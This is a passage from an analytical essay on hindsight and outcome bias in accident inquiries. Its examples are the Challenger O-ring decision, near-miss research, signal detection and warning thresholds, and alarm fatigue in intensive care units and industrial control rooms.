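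*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review of the field, confirms that warning people about the bias, the simplest remedy, has no discernible effect. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier experiments in which urging people to try harder or rewarding them for unbiased answers also failed.

Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about "consider the opposite", a method they call consistently effective, in which people explain how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 study by Arkes and others, neuropsychologists who had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct showed less bias, though still some.

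Two results suggest more caution. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. They averaged over many methods, so ineffective ones may have hidden one that worked. But Kamin and Rachlinski tested an exercise very similar to the neuropsychologists'. For 25 of their 51 jurors, the judge added a reminder that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the event might have gone differently or not happened at all. Of these jurors, 56.0% held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of the others.

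Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the jurors never did the exercise, since nobody made them write anything down. In the experiments that worked, people had to state their reasons. An investigator reading the email about the pump could write down two ways those failed starts might have led to no harm. For instance, another loose wire might have caused them, or the main pump might have kept running until the technician replaced the motor.

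A reviewer who lists alternative outcomes to counter hindsight bias should stop at two or three. In several experiments, people who had to produce ten found this difficult, concluded that the alternatives were far-fetched, and became more confident that the real outcome had been foreseeable. Accident reports also often contain statements like "If she had ordered the motor, two people would be alive," which describe a different outcome but offer a single satisfying cause. Roese and Vohs report that such thoughts increase the bias.

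Hiding the outcome from reviewers works better than any instruction, because it removes the source of the bias. The 25 planners in Duluth were in effect reviewers who didn't know the outcome, and only 24% of them wanted the operator. Hiding the flood changed the result by 33 percentage points, while the judge's reminder changed it by less than two. The legal scholars Wexler and Schopp suggested splitting trials so that jurors could decide on negligence before hearing about the harm. They admit that jurors would probably still guess from the existence of a trial that something bad had happened.

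To get around hindsight bias, investigators could give outside engineers all 200 of the chemical plant's concerns from that year, without saying which one preceded a death, and ask each engineer to choose 30 to follow up. Engineers who chose at random would pick that concern 15% of the time. If most of the engineers picked it, the manager would find it hard to argue that it looked like all the others, but if only about 15% did, the investigators would have little basis for saying that it stood out. This test would be difficult to run after a famous disaster, because engineers in the industry would recognize the concern.

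People can also record their judgments before the outcome is known. If the plant manager had written in March that she saw a 2% chance of a serious pump failure, nobody in August would need to rely on her memory or an investigator's guess about what she had thought. People could still call 2% a foolish estimate, but to judge whether it was, they would have to compare her estimates for the other 199 concerns with how many of those turned out to be real.

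## Whether the famous warnings stood out at the time

Inquiries almost never collect the other 199 concerns, so investigators cannot tell how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster. Choosing cases by how they ended is a mistake called selection on the outcome.

Suppose investigators look into ten explosions and find in every file a memo from an engineer who feared that somebody would die. Those files alone can't show whether such memos predict explosions, although the pattern suggests they do. If engineers at plants that never exploded wrote them just as often, the memos have no predictive value.

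In *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, Tufte (1997) calls "Compared with what?" the fundamental question of statistical analysis. His model is John Snow, the doctor who traced a London cholera epidemic in 1854 to a water pump in Broad Street. Besides mapping the deaths, Snow looked for people nearby who had escaped the disease, whom a list of victims would have left out. A local workhouse had its own well, and only five of its 535 inmates died of cholera. At the death rate of the surrounding streets, more than a hundred would have died.

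### One concern in 8,000

In a hypothetical large firm, staff raise 2,000 serious-sounding concerns a year. The firm has one disaster in 20 years, and investigators find five earlier concerns that pointed to it. Staff raised 40,000 concerns in that time, so one in 8,000 pointed to the disaster. A manager who spent an hour on each concern would work for about four years for every one that did.

That figure is somewhat unfair to the people who raised the concerns. Some of the other 39,995 probably described real dangers that somebody fixed before they caused a disaster, so the better a firm deals with its concerns, the more groundless they will look in its records.

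The concerns also differ in their features. A likelihood ratio measures how many times more often a feature appears in forewarnings, the concerns that warned of a real danger, than in other concerns. Suppose that 80% of forewarnings name a specific mechanism, such as a seal that stiffens in the cold, and that 8% of other concerns do. The likelihood ratio is 10, so when a concern names a specific mechanism, a reader should multiply by ten the odds that it is a forewarning. The table adds two more features, again with invented percentages.

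| What the reader knows | Share of forewarnings | Share of other concerns | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that somebody raised a concern | | | | 1 in 8,000 |
| It names a specific mechanism | 80% | 8% | 10 | about 1 in 800 |
| It also reports a breached limit | 60% | 3% | 20 | 1 in 41 |
| Independent sources also report it | 60% | 12% | 5 | 1 in 9 |

On these assumptions, about 13 concerns in 20 years would have all three features, few enough for a chief executive to read every one. But only 29% of forewarnings would have all three, so someone who waited for all three features would pass over most forewarnings.

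Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the features are unrelated. But an engineer who names a mechanism is more likely to mention a limit too, and three colleagues who got their worry from the same spreadsheet are one source, so the true odds would improve by less than the table shows. A firm could learn its own percentages only by keeping records of the concerns that came to nothing.

Whether 1 in 41 justifies stopping work depends on how much would be lost by stopping and by carrying on, as it did for the plant manager. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, by a risk analyst who studied the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, offers a way to calculate the best threshold for a warning. In some cases a single feature is nearly enough to tell the serious warnings from the rest, as a reading of explosive methane was at Pike River.

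### Boisjoly's memo

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chair, William Rogers, published so many of the documents that both sides of the argument about hindsight cite them.

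In June 1985 engineers took apart a space shuttle booster from an April flight. The first O-ring in its nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had eaten into the second. On July 31 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote a memo to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between booster segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would mean "a catastrophe of the highest order". According to Boisjoly's account at the Online Ethics Center, his boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE", and few people saw it until he read it to the Challenger commission.

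The memo has all three features from the table. Boisjoly named a mechanism. The gas had removed 0.171 inches of the first O-ring, although engineers had calculated a maximum of 0.090. Other people had also doubted the joint independently before the accident. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" in 1977, and in 1979 staff at an O-ring manufacturer told him that NASA was asking too much of the part.

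But Boisjoly asked for a team to solve the problem, not for a halt to flights. He got the team, which held its first official meeting on August 15. Four days later, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of damage to the seals. They concluded that it was "safe to continue flying existing design" as long as technicians checked the joints properly. Boisjoly also doesn't mention cold weather in the passages the commission quotes. He warned strongly that the joint could kill a crew, but he gave almost no reason to cancel one particular launch in January.

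The team's treatment is harder to defend. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report with "HELP!", complained that people were delaying the team "by every possible means", and added, "This is a red flag." In December Thiokol asked NASA to take the O-ring problem off the list of those under active review, although the team was still looking for a solution. The commission asked Brian Russell why he had drafted the request, and he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's director of engineering had wanted old items cleared.

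Marshall's tracking records listed the problem as closed five days before the launch, which its managers later called a clerical error. Someone could have objected to closing an unsolved problem without foreseeing an accident.

### The night before the launch

On January 27 forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, and that evening they held a teleconference with NASA, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed from testimony. Lund presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the O-rings on the coldest flight so far, in January 1985. The people on the call had evidence for and against launching.

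| Reasons for alarm | Reasons for confidence |
|---|---|
| On the flight at 53°F, hot gas had passed the first O-ring and turned the grease behind it jet black | Gas had also passed the first O-ring on a flight at 75°F |
| In a bench test at 50°F, a squeezed O-ring had not sprung back after ten minutes | In two gas-pressure tests at 30°F, an O-ring had sealed, though not in a real joint |
| The forecast was far below the temperature of any earlier flight | Test motors had fired on the ground at temperatures as low as 40°F |
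| The first O-ring might seal too slowly, when the backup could no longer be relied on | An O-ring with 0.125 inches cut out of it had still sealed, and the worst damage in a segment joint was 0.053 inches |

When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he could not. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch, but he would not go against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk privately. One of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and half an hour later the company recommended launching.

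Lund explained afterwards that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", when usually they had to prove that they were. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such proof was impossible. Even in the cold that destroyed Challenger, five of the joints did not fail. So an engineer with perfect knowledge of the danger could not have met the standard Lund thought he faced.

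Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, decided not to tell the officials above him about the dispute. At about 11:30 that night, he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, to tell him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. They could easily have mentioned the O-ring dispute in the same call, but they didn't. NASA had a written launch criterion for the weather where ships recovered the boosters, but none for the temperature of the joints. Mulloy maintained that the dispute belonged at his own level because no launch criterion had been violated.

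The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that fully informed officials would have launched Challenger. Part of its evidence was testimony from Gene Thomas, the launch director, that he would not have gone ahead if he had known of the 53°F recommendation. That testimony is weak evidence, because hardly anyone would say otherwise after seven deaths. Hardy's refusal to overrule the contractor is much better evidence, because he stated it the night before the launch.

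### Mixed, weak and routine signals

NASA's history of the Marshall center, *Power to Explore*, says the commission concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first expected to agree. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025) describes how she went to the National Archives looking for "amoral, calculating managers" and instead found people who consistently followed NASA's procedures. She also decided that the commission had misunderstood their language.

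According to Vaughan, in *System Effects*, signals that now look clear seemed mixed, weak or routine to engineers at the time. They were mixed because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. For example, the six flights after the cold flight of January 1985 had no damage in the joints between segments. A signal was weak when its circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Thiokol described the weather before that flight as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, but the weather was even colder a year later. Signals became routine when they came so often that they seemed part of how the machine worked. By late 1985, nearly every flight had some damage in the nozzle joints.

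Vaughan called the result normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of anomalies as normal after they cause no harm. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into one. By 1984 they had calculated that gas could burn no deeper than 0.090 inches and shown that a ring would seal with 0.095 inches missing, so they classed the damage as acceptable. When the damage reached 0.171 inches in a nozzle joint, they blamed a faulty pressure test, changed the test and kept flying. Feynman called the whole sequence "a kind of Russian roulette", but each step had an engineering argument behind it.

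Vaughan also explains why nobody higher up intervened. She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure can hide how serious a problem is, even when nobody is concealing anything. Senior reviewers at NASA depended on the analysis that project engineers sent them. In February 1985 Mulloy took an 18-page briefing on O-rings to one review. The briefing concluded that cold made a leak more likely. By the time the subject reached the top review, staff had cut the briefing to a single page that did not mention temperature.

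She overstates her evidence when she writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem. NASA's chief engineer testified that he would have demanded a new design if he had known that the joint had no reliable backup, and the head of the astronaut office called it "the secret seal". Both had reason to play down what they knew, but the single page supports their accounts.

Much of Vaughan's account supports Dekker's followers, since it shows how each decision made sense to the people who made it. But she also describes the years before the accident as "littered with early warning signs", and she notes that NASA halted flights over clear threats such as a cracked fuel duct. Her account suggests that a warning can be obvious to a newcomer but nearly invisible to people who have watched it develop over five years. The O-ring company's staff, who were newcomers in this sense, were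 worried immediately.

### What the earlier flights had shown

During the teleconference, managers made the same mistake that inquiries make, but with the opposite result. They compared temperatures only for the seven flights with O-ring damage. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and no pattern was visible. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident added the flights without damage to the comparison.

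| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with damage in segment joints |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

The boosters from one of the warmer flights sank, so engineers had inspected 23 sets. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. The true chance is a little higher, because the commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the data.

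Engineers at the time had another explanation. Technicians checked the seals before a flight by forcing air between the two O-rings, which could blow holes in the putty that kept hot gas away from them. They raised the pressure in early 1984, before all four cold flights. But the commission's flight-by-flight list shows that all four had damage in the segment joints, compared with two of the 11 warmer flights after the change. The pressure test cannot account for that difference, because all 15 flights had the higher pressure.

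In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis, which a University of Waterloo course uses to teach the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. They used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of joint failure changed with temperature. They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, the temperature of the joint when Challenger took off. Waiting for a 60°F day would have reduced it to about 2%.

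Those estimates extrapolate 22°F below the coldest flight with data, and the statisticians already knew which part had failed. That hindsight matters less here than in the analysis of the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor, because Thiokol's engineers had singled out the O-rings and the cold the afternoon before the launch. But even at a 13% risk, Challenger would probably have survived. Boisjoly would then have looked like an engineer who had nearly delayed a launch for nothing, and managers could have cited a successful launch at 31°F the next time somebody worried about the cold.

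### Who should have drawn the chart?

Tufte blames the Challenger accident on "fooling around with displays that obscured the data". Thiokol's engineers sent NASA 13 charts, but none of them plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. Tufte drew that graph, giving each flight a damage score, such as 11 for the flight at 53°F and 4 for the one at 75°F. He believes that if people had seen it, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather."

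Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) defend the engineers. Boisjoly was one of those engineers, so he was defending his own work. They write that the engineers had tried but failed to get the temperatures for all the earlier flights, and that Tufte mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. They also argue that Tufte scored the wrong kind of damage. Most of what he counted was erosion, in which hot gas burns into a ring that has already sealed, but the engineers feared blow-by, in which gas escapes past a ring that has not sealed.

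The first reply clears the engineers of carelessness but makes their employers look worse. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever analyzed the full flight history, and nobody should have had to begin that analysis at nine o'clock the night before a launch.

The point about blow-by is correct as engineering, but it weakens the statistical case. Gas had passed the first O-ring in a segment joint on only two earlier flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, too few to establish a trend. The engineers had to rely on what they had seen when they opened the joints. After the cold flight, the grease was black around as much as 110 degrees of the ring's circumference, while after the warm one it was light gray around 30 to 40 degrees. Boisjoly showed Thiokol's managers the photographs that night and could not persuade them. Tufte's graph might have worked better, but he cannot know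 that it would have persuaded managers who had already dismissed the photographs.

### Near misses as good news

Several of the managers' arguments started from the fact that damaged O-rings had always held. People often react to narrow escapes this way. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* observes that until something bad happens, most people take near misses for false alarms, and almost only safety professionals see them as warnings.

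In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students, NASA employees and contractors rate a project manager. His mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and was saved only by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both very differently from the one whose mission failed. This is outcome bias occurring before any accident, so a manager who takes a bad risk and gets away with it will probably hear no criticism.

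In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same information about how often a failure occurred, but gave only some of them a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those participants felt safer and chose the riskier option more often, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) extended the work to hazards such as hurricanes in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, and found that people underestimate a danger when they think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

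Surviving a near miss is some evidence of safety, but usually not much. If the shuttle had a 4% chance of disaster on every flight, it would have had a 38% chance of completing 24 flights in a row. Mulloy's 24 successes were consistent with a risk that no airline would accept. They also included no launch near 31°F.

These experiments suggest that other people in Mulloy's position would have found the record about as reassuring as he did, which supports Dekker's doubts about firing managers. They also give companies good reason to have someone who was not involved review near misses.

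### A log of everything else

Nobody can say how much the O-rings stood out at NASA without knowing what else worried people there. The official who signed the joint's waiver in 1983 told the commission that the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the program. In 1988 the head of NASA's mission-safety office and some astronauts were worried about the heat-resistant tiles. NASA had a list of critical hazards, but according to the National Academies, a NASA representative did not show an expert committee a method for ranking them until May 1987, more than a year after the accident. The commission's chapter on the history of the accident follows one joint through more than a decade but does not do the same for the engines or the tiles.

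Outside engineers could judge a case like this without knowing the outcome, as with the chemical plant's 200 concerns, but only if the company had kept a complete log. It would need to include every concern in its original words, with its date, even those that somebody fixed or that came to nothing. The engineers could also say who should have heard about each one. Real figures from the log could replace the invented percentages in the table of likelihood ratios.

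A log of written concerns would still have missed Ebeling's warning. He told his colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more boosters until somebody fixed the joint. Asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

Even a short log of the 24 earlier launches would help in judging the night of January 27, because NASA could count how often a contractor had advised against launching and then reversed itself within the hour. If this had happened a dozen times, Reinartz could reasonably have thought the argument over the O-rings was routine, but if it had never happened, he had a reason to call Aldrich that didn't depend on understanding O-rings.

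## How many alarms people can act on

If every NASA manager had reported every dispute like the one over the O-rings, Aldrich would have heard about it, but among so many others that he might not have seen why this one mattered.

Readers of inquiry reports often conclude that more warnings should reach the top. Boeing's lawyers argued the opposite, saying that if everything is a red flag, nothing is. The right answer depends on how many warnings the people at the top already receive and how they respond to extra ones. The best records on this come from hospitals and control rooms, where machines count the alarms.

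### Trading misses for false alarms

In signal detection theory, the number of mistakes a person makes depends on two separate things, her sensitivity and her threshold. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell real dangers from harmless concerns. Her threshold is how worrying a concern has to look before she acts on it.

Suppose the manager of the invented chemical plant scores each of her 200 concerns for how worrying it looks. The eight real dangers score higher on average than the other 192, but the two groups' scores overlap. Sensitivity is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, as in Cohen's d. If the scores follow bell curves, her six hits and 24 false alarms imply a sensitivity of about 1.8. The table shows her average results with other thresholds and with better information.

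| | Sensitivity | Concerns followed up | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 1.8 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Her actual threshold | 1.8 | 30 | 2 | 24 |
| Looser threshold | 1.8 | 100 | fewer than 1 | 92 |
| Better information | 3.0 | 13 | 1 | 6 |

Moving the threshold only trades missed dangers for false alarms, or the reverse. If a measurement raised her sensitivity to 3.0, she would give as few false alarms as under the strict threshold but miss one danger instead of four.

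Suppose she sends the concerns to an executive who cannot tell the real dangers from the false alarms. If she sends 30 and he responds to 60% of them, he will deal with 3.6 real dangers on average. If she sends 100 and he responds to only 40%, he will deal with 3.1, even though he works through more than twice as many reports. The looser threshold makes the plant safer only if his response rate falls by less than about a fifth.

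### When a warning is worth passing on

Acting on a warning makes sense when the expected cost of ignoring it is higher than the expected cost of acting for nothing. Written in terms of likelihood ratios, the rule is:

likelihood ratio > odds against danger × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Take the large firm whose staff raise 2,000 concerns a year and which has one disaster in 20 years. Assume this time that only one of the 40,000 concerns pointed to the disaster, which cost $4 billion. The odds against any one concern being real are then 39,999 to 1. If each response below would have prevented the disaster, the rule gives these thresholds:

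| Response | Cost if there was no danger | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer inspects for a week | $20,000 | 0.2 |
| The plant stops one unit for a week | $1 million | 10 |
| The plant closes for three months | $100 million | 1,000 |

Inspecting all 2,000 concerns would cost $40 million a year, compared with an average annual loss of $200 million from the disaster. The firm should therefore send an engineer even for many concerns with a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning that their features are more typical of harmless concerns.

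Stopping a unit needs a ratio of about 10, which is what a concern that named a specific mechanism had in the earlier invented figures. About 8% of harmless concerns also named one, so 160 times a year the firm would face a borderline case for stopping a unit. If it stopped a unit each time, only about one stop in 4,000 would be for the real danger, and the firm would wait 25 years on average for that stop.

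No workforce would treat the 3,000th stop like the first. If supervisors still shut the unit but searched it so carelessly that they found only half the real dangers, each stop would be worth half as much and the ratio needed would double to 20. The rule treats the cost of a false alarm as a fixed sum, here a week's lost production. But false alarms also make people slower to believe the next warning, and that harm grows with every false alarm.

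### The price of crying wolf

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this reasoning to weather warnings, starting with Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour lose $60 of work, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms might then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

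Roulston and Smith model the villagers' impatience by assuming that the chance of a response equals the warning threshold, so a forecaster who warns at 10% gets a response one time in ten, and one who waits for certainty always gets one. In the simplest version of their model, where all forecast probabilities are equally common, the best threshold is about 58% when acting costs very little compared with the possible loss. For the village, their formula gives 59%, almost six times the threshold for people who never lose patience.

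That result depends on a made-up relationship between false alarms and response, and Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the real one is poorly understood. They find that a better threshold helps little for disasters. When confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, choosing the best threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5%. A firm in that position would gain more from better evidence or from making false alarms easier to tolerate.

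One way to limit the damage from false alarms is to explain them. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on public warnings, advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as readily as before. The damage from repeated false alarms is harder to repair, and people become less likely to act early on hazards that produce many of them.

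Roulston and Smith also recommend that forecasters state probabilities and leave the decision to the people who bear the consequences. An engineer who writes "about a 3% chance" gives an executive more information than one who writes "red flag". Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, report that such probabilities improved decisions in earlier studies, although people did not get the full benefit from them.

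### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Laboratory experiments give some idea of the real relationship. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had students run a simulated chemical plant. The students did mental arithmetic while a monitor inspected containers of the product and raised an alarm over suspect ones. For every student, the monitor caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of bad containers so that between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group.

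In the first experiment, the students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. They ended up responding to about 16% of alarms when one in ten was true, but responded to almost all when seven or nine in ten were true. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

This was mostly sensible, because the students lost as many points for a miss as for a false alarm. In a real plant, a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their 138 students used a worse strategy, responding to roughly the same proportion of alarms as were true. If a quarter of alarms are true and someone responds to a quarter of them without being able to tell which are true, she will catch only a quarter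 of the real dangers and waste three-quarters of her responses.

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let students check an alarm against reliable data, which took about eight seconds. With that option, hardly anyone ignored alarms. Even students who knew that 90% of their alarms were false checked nearly every one, and they made the right decision about 98% of the time. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference. But when the researchers added a third task, students with the least reliable alarms went back to ignoring most of them.

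Checking also reduced the amount of other work students did. Among students whose alarms were true half the time or less, those who could check completed about 61 arithmetic orders, compared with 75 for those who could not. A company that wants its managers to take doubtful warnings seriously should therefore give them a quick way to check and enough spare time to use it.

In Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, people's ability to spot important alarms did not depend on whether these made up 2% or 10% of the total, but it did depend on whether an alarm came every second or every eight seconds. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people watching road scenes ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were reliable, and earlier driving studies disagree about how much false alarms matter. So the volume of warnings can be a problem even when their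 quality is unchanged, and nobody can apply a response rate from one of these experiments to a real company.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood pressure passes a limit. Designers usually set these limits to catch the slightest deviation. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) calls this the fail-safe approach and attributes most false alarms in safety work to it.

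Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five San Francisco intensive care units for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

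One patient with a weak heart signal caused 45% of the reviewed alarms, so the 88.8% false-alarm rate reflects that patient more than intensive care in general. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Even true alarms were rarely emergencies. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm. Only 12 were for true episodes lasting 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

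Some of the alarms were easy to prevent. One patient's heart beat 130 to 135 times a minute, and the monitor's upper limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit to 150 or silenced the repeated messages for a rhythm disorder the staff already knew about, so the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but not nurses' responses, so their figures do not show how many emergencies nurses missed. They also describe a death in 2010, when a patient's heart stopped after several alarms for a low heart rate and nobody on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. It may have been, but nurses who fear blame also have a reason to say they do not remember an alarm.

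Recent studies describe the problem more fully but don't settle how large it is. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) defines alarm fatigue as slower and less frequent response to alarms, and cites several studies in which more than 60% of alarms got no timely response. It also reports that a US hospital accreditor recorded 98 cases of harm linked to alarms between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths, and that the true number may be up to ten times higher. But a slow response is often the right one, for example when a nurse can see that a patient set off the alarm by brushing his teeth.

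*Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses* (2026) pooled a few studies and found a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout. Constant alarms may exhaust nurses, or exhausted nurses may find alarms harder to bear. If fatigue simply built up with exposure, nurses who worked more days would have more alarm fatigue. But Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, found no such difference among 70 German nurses. The small sample could have missed an effect, as could nurses who cope badly with alarms choosing to work fewer days.

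### Turning alarms down

Hospitals have tried to cut the number of alarms. In one American study, nurses adjusted the alarm limits for heart rate and breathing by 15%, and alarms that needed no action fell by 43%. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review that includes this study, reports that the reduction was achieved "without compromising patient safety".

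That is encouraging, but emergencies are so rare that a short trial can easily fail to detect a rise in misses. San Francisco's five units had 12 long episodes of ventricular tachycardia in a month. If nurses in a trial caught all 12, the true miss rate could still be as high as about one in five.

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) compared alarms before and after nurses received training and a manual. False alarms fell from 79.5% of 694 alarms to 48.9% of 522. These figures imply that the number of true alarms rose from about 141 to 262. Perhaps the nurses' new settings caught events that the old ones had missed. Or perhaps the patients in the second period were sicker, in which case the manual may deserve less credit for the lower share of false alarms.

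Changing alarm settings may not change how nurses feel about alarms. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) tried new default limits and a standard training session in one unit, and concluded in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* that the two were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) reports more success with an inexpensive reminder to follow a set alarm routine. Nurses who used it responded 15% to 23% faster, while a comparison group did not improve. Faster responses should help in an emergency, but they do not show that nurses missed fewer emergencies.

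### Milford Haven and the control room

On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff had already faced "a barrage of alarms" for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. They almost certainly knew that something was wrong, but so many alarms would have been little help in finding out what. Research that HSE commissioned found similar problems at many other sites, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

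The Longford gas plant in Australia had a similar problem before its 1998 explosion. Operators dealt with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day, and investigators of one earlier incident counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, an industry briefing note, reports that the operators routinely ignored alarms.

Engineers have since agreed on rough limits. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator in normal running, because an operator needs about that long to understand a problem, act and see whether the action worked. More than two in ten minutes is poor. Even when the plant is in trouble, the target is no more than ten in any ten minutes. Longford's bad shift averaged 118 alarms every ten minutes.

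By this standard, intensive care is also overloaded. A nurse looking after two average beds in San Francisco would have heard about 2.6 alarms every ten minutes, day and night, not counting those from her colleagues' patients.

The IChemE Safety Centre also recommends that only about 5% of alarms carry the highest priority. If the share is much larger, either the plant is "grossly unsafe" or somebody has assigned the priorities badly. By comparison, 78% of the entries on NASA's list of critical shuttle hazards were in the most serious class, although the list covered possible failures rather than alarms.

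The regulator's most useful principle for companies is that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Applying this principle to written concerns would rule out reports that an executive can only "note". The VIP jet's warning light would also have failed it, because the light came with no instructions for the pilots.

HSE's *Control systems* assumes that even in a well-designed system an operator will fail to take the right action about one time in ten, or at best one time in 100. If warnings had to pass through three people who each failed one time in ten, about 27% would get lost. That is a reason to put fewer people between a warning and whoever can act on it. That person will often be a shift supervisor with the authority to stop the unit, and only occasionally a director.

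### From the bedside to the boardroom

A director who attends a few meetings a year is limited by time, rather than by alarm fatigue as a nurse is. A safety committee that meets six times a year and spends half an hour of each meeting on individual concerns has three hours a year for them, enough to discuss nine for 20 minutes each. If staff raise 2,000 concerns a year, someone else has to screen out the other 1,991.

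A director also gets much less feedback. A nurse can look at the patient and usually knows within a minute whether the alarm was false. Before the experiment began, the students in the simulated plant practiced on 100 containers, and a buzzer sounded after every wrong decision. At nine concerns a year, a director would need 11 years to see 100, and she might never learn which were false and which somebody had quietly fixed. So there is little reason to expect her responses to follow the laboratory curves.

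Other features of a boardroom help her. She can take a week over a decision that a nurse has to make in seconds, and she can send somebody to check. In the experiments, being able to check nearly eliminated ignored alarms. She also has less reason to worry about getting too many warnings from a single cause. One loose wire can set off the same bedside alarm a thousand times, but a company can easily combine a thousand reports about one valve before they reach her.

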